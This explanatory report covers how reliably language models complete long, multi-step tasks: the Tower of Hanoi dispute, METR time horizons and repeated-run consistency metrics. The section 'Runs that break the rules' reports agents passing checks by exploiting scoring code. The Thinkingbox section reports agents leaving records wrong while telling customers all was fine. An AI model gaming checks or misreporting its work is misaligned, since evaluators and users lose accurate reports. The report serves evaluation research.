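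Social logic was much harder. The five models failed 1,953 of their 2,000 attempts. Claude did best but solved only 35% of the five-step problems and 5% of the ten-step ones. Chapra and colleagues calculate from its fitted per-step accuracy of 0.863 that it would reach 50% success at about 4.7 steps. That estimate is probably too high, since the same accuracy predicts 48% success at five steps and 23% at ten. A few correct answers on much longer problems raised the fitted value, and many of those answers were probably lucky. Claude made errors in its written steps in 56% of the social-logic problems it answered correctly.

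Chapra and colleagues suggest that the design of these networks causes the collapse, because models of very different ability all made their first mistake after about three or four steps. But each step in this task is much larger than in the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change the relationships in many of them. A model that judged all 45 pairs independently, with 99.7% accuracy on each, would get the whole step right only 87% of the time.

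The wording of the problem also affected accuracy. At 15 steps, Claude scored 0% both with the ordinary prompt and when it had to restate every relationship after each step. It solved four of 20 problems (20%) when the prompt gave each agent a labelled position. If the limit came purely from the network's design, changing the labels shouldn't affect it. Testing reasoning models would reveal the most about the cause, and Chapra and colleagues say they intend to do this.

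If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. For a task that a single error ruins, this estimate is optimistic only if the risk of a first error grows as the task goes on. It is sometimes called optimistic because an early error corrupts everything after it, but that corruption doesn't lower the chance of success, since the task has already failed.

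### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

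In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models of early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sampled 25 answers at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well within their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving ability and may be facing a fundamental barrier.

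A constant error rate would produce much of the collapse without any such barrier. This is what p^n predicts for two rates:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

When success is plotted against the number of disks, a steady 1% error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse between six and nine disks. Cutting the error rate tenfold delays the collapse by only about three disks. DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with this. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. An error rate that gives 18.2% success over the 255 moves for eight disks gives about 3% over the 511 moves for nine, and at that success rate 25 attempts would all fail a little over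 40% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the Apple result to errors in execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed. On this reading, supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models already had one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the same view with a version of the puzzle that is harder to recite from memory. This version labels ten disks at random instead of in order of size, and asks for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a model in which small random errors accumulate.

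*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one failure on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle move by move. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without reasoning, attempted the seven-disk version, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is against the rules. It then produced another 40 moves, many of them invalid, and its output ended at move 63 with the statement that all the disks were in place.

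Lawsen raised three objections to the Apple paper, about the length of the answers, the River Crossing puzzle and the format in which models had to reply. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and has since corrected some of his original argument.

At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping all puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version. They also point out that the collapse came at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. Lawsen accepts this, but suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon. The position of the errors doesn't fit that explanation very well. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, but a model cutting its answer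 short would have written correct moves until it stopped.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another person's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen noticed that some of the puzzles in the Apple test had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. A boat for three can serve no more than five pairs, yet the original paper had marked models as wrong for failing with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. They maintain that the correction doesn't affect their conclusion, because most models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution.

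Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one is poor evidence of reasoning. That is fair, but the standard list of moves may also be in the training data. The program test does show that a model can state a correct method that it can't reliably carry out move by move, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it has no method.

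In the revised Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with ordinary sampling, so unlucky sampling was not the main cause. This doesn't count against the compounding formula, which requires only that some moves go wrong, because a model's most probable move can still be wrong.

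Some of the Apple findings don't fit a constant error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, although the chance of an error on each move should have been the same. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves. Lawsen argues that the work each move takes can explain the difference between the puzzles, because the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are also rarer in the training data. The drop in the amount of reasoning remains unexplained, since p^n doesn't describe how much a model writes.

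The evidence supports the collapse but not the claim of a fundamental barrier. The revised paper omits most of the disputed cases, and the models of early 2025 still failed on puzzles that fitted easily within their limits. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that lacks a general method from one that has a method and makes a mistake about once in a hundred moves.

### Deeper searches with shorter answers

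The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test because the length of its answer grows exponentially with the number of disks. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, avoided this with DeepRD, a dataset of problems that a simple program can solve in time proportional to their size. In each problem, the model is given a list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another.

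They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can tell which first move is right. Suppose the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. From 5, the solver can go to 4 or 3. One more round of search shows that 4 leads only to 1 and 3 leads to 6, so the lookahead is 2. The same problem can be written as a proof, with each link rewritten as a statement such as "everyone who is A is B". In that version, the model only has to give the next step.

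On the hard problems in NLGraph, an older test of this kind, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for DeepSeek-V3, which aren't reasoning models. But Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead of those problems is at most about 1.8. The graphs had many points, but a solver rarely had to look more than two rounds ahead. DeepRD has 2,220 problems, including ones with a lookahead of up to 800, and the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough.

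Accuracy also fell sharply with length on graphs that were single chains, where there is nothing to search and the model only has to copy out one link after another. This task is similar to Sinha and colleagues' running total, and the result suggests that execution errors account for at least part of the drop. Rameshkumar and colleagues prefer the explanation that models don't generalise beyond the complexity of the examples they usually see in training. An abrupt drop doesn't show which explanation is right, because a small, constant error rate could also produce one. At 99% accuracy per link, a model would complete a path of 10 links 90% of the time, 100 links 37% of the time and 800 links about 0.03% of the time.

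How much this matters in practice depends on how many steps real problems take. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the complexity of large knowledge graphs and collections of proofs, and found that most examples were within the range where reasoning models succeed, but a small share were far outside it. One question, about the number of asteroids found between two named ones, would take 177 steps in a database built from Wikidata. The models' ability to check real mathematical proofs also fell sharply as the proofs got longer. A user could therefore get good answers to ordinary questions for months, then a wrong answer to one that looks no different but needs many more steps.

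### Newer models and the use of code

The models in the Apple and DeepRD experiments all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their exact limits are out of date. Newer models fail only on harder problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. On puzzles with many constraints or steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels 1 and 3. GPT-5 Pro, from late 2025, did best. It was reliable up to level 5 or 6 on most of the nine puzzles but eventually failed too, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was close behind. Models got furthest on puzzles with a simple repeating structure, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and failed sooner on those where many constraints interact, such as colouring a graph.

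*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) separates the difficulty of a late step from the effect of earlier mistakes. The model has to reconstruct a hidden rule one term at a time. The rule takes a string of zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1, and each of its terms can flip that answer. The model receives the first g terms, all correct, and a new set of examples, and has to find the next term. To do so, it must work out which known terms flip the answer in each example, undo those flips and look for a pattern in what remains.

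The experimenters supply the earlier terms, so no earlier mistake can carry over. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as g increased, in small models and, at greater depths, in frontier ones. Predicting a term requires undoing more flips as g grows, so small errors can compound within what the experiment counts as a single step. When the models could write and run code, Koplow and colleagues didn't see the same collapse, even in small models. The program did the repetitive part, and the model only had to specify it correctly.

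Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare using them to using integration software in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. That is a good reason to exclude code from a test of what a model can do unaided. But the test's results are a poor guide to how a current model will perform in a harness that lets it run programs, because the unaided models failed on the kind of repetitive steps that programs do best.

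But code only helps with steps that someone can write as a program. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy for that, and that calling the right tools in the right order also takes reliable execution. An agent choosing a flight can use a program to add up the fares, but it still has to decide whether a shorter journey is worth the extra money. In a long project, the model has to make many such judgments itself, and nobody has measured its accuracy on them as precisely as on sums and disks.

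## How long a task models can complete

Researchers can also give a model a whole task and record whether it finishes, without measuring its accuracy at each step. METR, a research nonprofit, does this with tasks that skilled people have also attempted. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and reports each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

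The time horizon isn't how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a piece of code in one go.

### From human working times to a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, its length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality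 checks.

METR then runs the model in a harness six times on each task, with a limit on time and tokens, and automatically checks whether each run succeeded. Each task must be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

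Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human working time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ln H − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = H, the formula gives exactly one half. The horizon for any other success rate s is

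H_s = H × ((1 − s) / s)^(1/k)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR figures that give OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two values imply a k of about 0.815. With this k, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, so a model with a 50% horizon of about two hours may still complete some much longer tasks.

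### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, however far into the task it is. This is the compounding formula p^n with minutes in place of steps, and success then falls in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

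P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

The 50% horizon H is the half-life. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

H_80 = H × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × H

A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about three hours and 13 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32 for every half-life, so measuring it is a convenient way to test the theory.

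The measured ratios are lower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons for models up to early 2025, a ratio of about 0.2. Some later models have had even lower ratios. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo.

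| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 0.10 |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. This could mean that models were getting better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. But the estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain some of the difference, and METR considers the long-run trends at 50% and 80% very similar. By early 2026, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a few hours. The writer and investor Ramez Naam rounds it to four in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though he criticizes how people use METR's results.

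The estimates also depend on the fitting method. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme fits), and the 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours.

### What a flatter curve says about failures

A low ratio means that success falls more gradually with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. The next table compares two curves for Opus 4.6, the logistic curve that fits both of its horizons and the half-life model. Both curves pass through 50% at 12 hours.

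| Human working time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

On the logistic curve, the language model fails about one in 14 ten-minute tasks, while the half-life model predicts one in 100. The language model also completes far more two-day tasks than the half-life model predicts. Task length is therefore a fairly weak guide to which tasks this language model will fail.

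One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Each group follows Ord's model exactly, but the overall success rate falls to 80% at about 44 minutes and to 50% at about 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. The tasks with the short half-life account for nearly all the early failures, and the others account for most of the successes on long tasks.

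In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an independent 50% chance of success on each of six runs, it would have succeeded on all six in only one task in 64. Many of its failures were therefore specific to certain tasks, and retrying those tasks wouldn't have helped.

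This weakens the claim that the half-life model explains all failures, but not the idea that errors accumulate within a task. A language model might have a small, steady risk of a slip while repairing a database, but no chance on a task that needs a technique it doesn't know. An overall success rate combines both kinds of failure. Faulty tasks can also flatten the curve, because even a reliable model will fail a ten-minute task if the check is broken.

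The curves differ most at high success rates. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while extending the logistic curve gives about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, explaining that measuring them would take many more very short tasks and that the results would depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks. Someone who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100 can't safely work out a suitable task length from its 50% horizon.

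### The trend up to November 2026

The 50% horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GPT-5's figure is higher here than in the table above because METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year. For the more recent models in that period, the horizon doubled faster, about every four months.

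By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. A 50% horizon is easy to locate when a model succeeds on most tasks below a certain length and fails on most above it. If the model also succeeds on many of the longest tasks available, there is little data to show where its success rate crosses 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at just five of those (METR, 2026). Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated".

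The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the estimate literally, and notes that human completion times are more often guessed for the long tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

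METR published a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

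A doubling time of 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she put a 20% chance on anything above about 40 hours. A horizon of a working week would be near the top of that range some months before the year ends, although her forecast was for METR's older software tasks, not the new suite.

### How wrong the human times could be

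Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Week-long tasks are expensive to time because METR would have to pay several skilled people for a week each, and some would fail. How much errors in the estimates matter depends on whether the estimates are wrong by the same factor for short and long tasks.

If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks are wrong, the doubling time changes too. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September implies a doubling time of about four months. If the 40-hour tasks actually take 20 hours, the doubling time is nine and a half months. METR fits its trend to many models, so its own estimate would change less than this, but the newest points depend most on guesses about how long tasks take.

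METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were included, because successful times alone underestimate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data.

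Other errors in the human times make models look better. The people METR times have little background for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast, so a task rated at a working week might take that person half a day.

The logistic curve also assumes that doubling the human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one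 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

Given the flat stretch, much of the apparent growth from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to o1, at 40, would have needed relatively little improvement. The 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are between 20 and 27 minutes, near the upper end of that stretch. If a model does about as well on 5-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way, so it would be a mistake to read much into a difference of a few minutes between those three models.

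### Runs that break the rules

Agents sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the work, for instance by finding and exploiting the code that scores them. METR searches for runs where this happened using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. They still have to decide what a rule-breaking run shows about the model's ability.

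In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs that broke the rules. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate and assumes the model couldn't have completed those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes raises it by crediting the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but discards evidence, probably about the hardest tasks, where models are most likely to cheat.

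The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Such differences are larger when the fitted curve is flat. On the curve fitted to Opus 4.6, raising the success rate near the midpoint by five percentage points moves the 50% horizon from 12 hours to almost 17. When a model has also solved most of the long tasks, reclassifying a few runs can move the point where the curve crosses 50% from within the suite's range of task lengths to far beyond it.

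### Long horizons and sustained reasoning

Even cautious readings of these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can answer short questions but can't sustain long work. Suppose a 12-hour task requires one important decision per minute of human time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that completes half of such tasks would have to get 99.9% of its 720 decisions right. For a 40-hour task, the figure is 99.97%. Either the models make very few serious errors or they fix many of those they make, and both count as sustained reasoning in any practical sense. The original METR paper attributed the progress up to early 2025 to better logical reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability during a task.

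This evidence remains despite the uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Even if the true horizon of the best models were only a tenth of a working week, it would be four hours, about 60 times GPT-4's.

A task that takes a person a week doesn't necessarily require a week's worth of dependent steps from a model. A person may spend the first day reading unfamiliar code that a model can take in within minutes. An agent working on software can also run its code, read the error message and try again, so an early mistake needn't ruin the later work. A long horizon therefore shows that the model and its harness can finish the job together, but it is weaker evidence of how long the model could reason correctly without such feedback.

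Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In mid-2025, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons were growing about equally fast in both areas.

METR's software tasks are unusually tidy because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and rarely involve other people. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would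 take four to eight hours.

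## Whether the same question gets the same answer

In METR's tests, GPT-5 completed some tasks on certain attempts and failed them on others. Someone who gives it such a task once could get either result. An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks are like this, so evaluators also use two measures that score several attempts together.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has a stricter counterpart called pass^k, which is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

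pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model with p = 0.8 has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%. Pass^5 uses the same compounding formula as before, applied to whole attempts instead of steps.

Nobody knows p exactly. Evaluators instead run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what would happen if they picked k of those n runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

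pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model succeeds on three of five runs and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs, of which three contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2. Squaring overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky count raises the square by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

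A benchmark's pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It depends heavily on how much the model's success rate varies between tasks. At a pass@1 of 50%, a model with even odds on every task has a pass^10 of about 0.1%, while one that always completes the same half of the tasks has a pass^10 of 50%. How quickly pass^k falls as k grows therefore shows whether a model's failures are scattered across the benchmark or concentrated on particular tasks.

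Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check every attempt and discard the bad ones, as with proofs that a computer can verify. Pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as handling refund requests.

### Why the answers differ

The most obvious cause is sampling. Two runs soon contain different text, and the rest of each run builds on it.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but a model on a public server can still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The AI company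 Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason that models give different answers at temperature zero.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can determine which one ranks higher, and all the text after it may then differ. Engineers can prevent this by making the order of the sums independent of the batch, though this makes the model somewhat slower.

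Removing all randomness wouldn't make a model dependable. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of sampled runs. Without randomness, it will always get that exact text right or always get it wrong. Its pass^20 on any benchmark will then equal its pass@1, which looks like perfect consistency. But a user who words the question slightly differently may get the opposite result, so a good test of consistency has to vary the wording as well as repeat the run.

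### Twenty attempts at the same business task

The most detailed repeated-run results for recent models come from Thinkingbox, a simulated set of business systems that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Its 507 tasks cover retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT desk and staff support at a consultancy. In a typical task, a customer wants to change part of an order. The agent must find the right order, check the company's policy, ask for any missing confirmation and update only that record. A second language model plays the customer and reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them.

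When the conversation ends, a program checks the database. The attempt passes only if every required change was made and nothing else changed. For 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain conditions. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.50%. Its pass^20 was 47.53%, meaning it passed all 20 attempts on about 241 of the 507 tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts only about 0.03% of the time. Users could have relied on it for those 241 tasks if they had known which ones they were.

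Openly released models were much less consistent. Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, had a pass@1 of 57.37%, only nine points behind Opus 5, but a pass^20 of 17.60%, 30 points behind. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed about 11% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, failed about 11% on all 20, and had mixed results on the remaining four-fifths.

That gives Qwen a pass@20 of 89.35%, well above any model's pass@1. A company couldn't easily use this, because the experiment resets the database after each failure and a real business can't. The first attempt may have refunded the wrong customer before the second begins. Someone would also have to notice the mistake. In about 10% of failures, averaged over the models, the agent successfully changed a record but left the database in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the customer that everything was fine.

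Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ each time. Real customers vary too, so the results are still a fair guide to what a business would see, but they are less suitable for measuring randomness in the agent alone.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses an old idea from statistics to separate consistent failure from erratic failure. If a model gives a numerical answer X to a question whose correct answer is y, its average squared error splits into two parts:

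average of (X − y)² = (average of X − y)² + variance of X

The first part is the square of the bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth. The second part, the variance, measures how much its answers scatter. If the correct answer is 70, a model that always outputs 78 has a squared error of 64, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 62 half the time and 78 the other half also has a squared error of 64, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. The paper defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

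Across the tasks and models in the study, this share grew as the models spent longer reasoning and taking actions. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce it, and in several experiments the larger models were more incoherent than the smaller ones. Longer reasoning leaves more chances for a small random mistake to change the final answer, and different mistakes lead to different wrong answers. But long reasoning may also be a sign that the model is already stuck, since a model that is making no progress on a problem tends to write more.

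A larger share of variance doesn't necessarily mean more errors. If training removed most of a model's systematic mistakes but none of the random ones, its total error would fall while its incoherence rose.

The same split works for tasks that a program marks as pass or fail. If a model succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is bias and the second is variance. For a task with p = 0.1, the failure rate of 90% consists of 81 points of bias and 9 of variance. With p = 0.9, the failure rate is 10%, with 1 point of bias and 9 of variance.

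Li and colleagues publish a standard error for each model's pass@1, which reflects how much the model's success rate differs between tasks. Putting that standard error into the formula for the sampling error of a repeated exam gives the estimates below of the two parts for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Failure rate | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 30 | 4 |
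| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 28 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 35 | 13 |

Bias accounts for most of the failures in every model listed, and for nearly all of them in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These two models mostly fail the same tasks repeatedly, which is hard to explain as occasional random slips by a very capable model. Li and colleagues classify 97% of Astra's failed attempts and 96% of Opus 5's as problems with tools, such as failing to recover when a lookup finds nothing or continuing as if a rejected action had worked. They caution that these labels describe what is visible in the record of a run and may not identify the cause.

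Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 fail at almost the same rate but need different remedies. Rerunning would fix more of GPT-5.4's failures than Opus 5's, if someone could tell which attempts had failed. Fixing Opus 5's failures would take a change to the model, the instructions or the tools. Some of the apparent bias could also come from faults in the benchmark, because a model fails a task with a broken check every time. Li and colleagues tested the tasks and removed broken and ambiguous ones, but audits of other benchmarks have found many faults after similar filtering.

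### Repeated runs on spreadsheets, code and professional work

Scores also drop on other benchmarks that repeat their tasks, though the size of the drop depends on the number of attempts. In AA-AnalystAgent, a model has to find figures that take some work to extract from real spreadsheets and reports. One question, according to IBTimes UK, is how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the benchmark's questions right on all five attempts.

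Quite different models could get that score. If a model failed all the other questions on every attempt, its pass@1 would also be 62.5%. If it failed each of them on only one attempt in five, its pass@1 would be 92.5%. An analyst who checks every figure would find the second model far more useful, but an analyst who can't check anything would be in about the same position with either.

SWE Atlas tests agents on 284 programming tasks other than the usual bug fixes: answering questions about how a codebase works, writing tests for it, or reorganising its code without changing its behavior. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues ran each task three times in *SWE Atlas* (2026). GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's own coding harness, had a pass@1 of 43.49% and a pass^3 (the share of tasks passed all three times) of 29.2%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^3 would have been only about 8%, so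 its successes were also concentrated on particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell further, from 31.63% to 14.4%.

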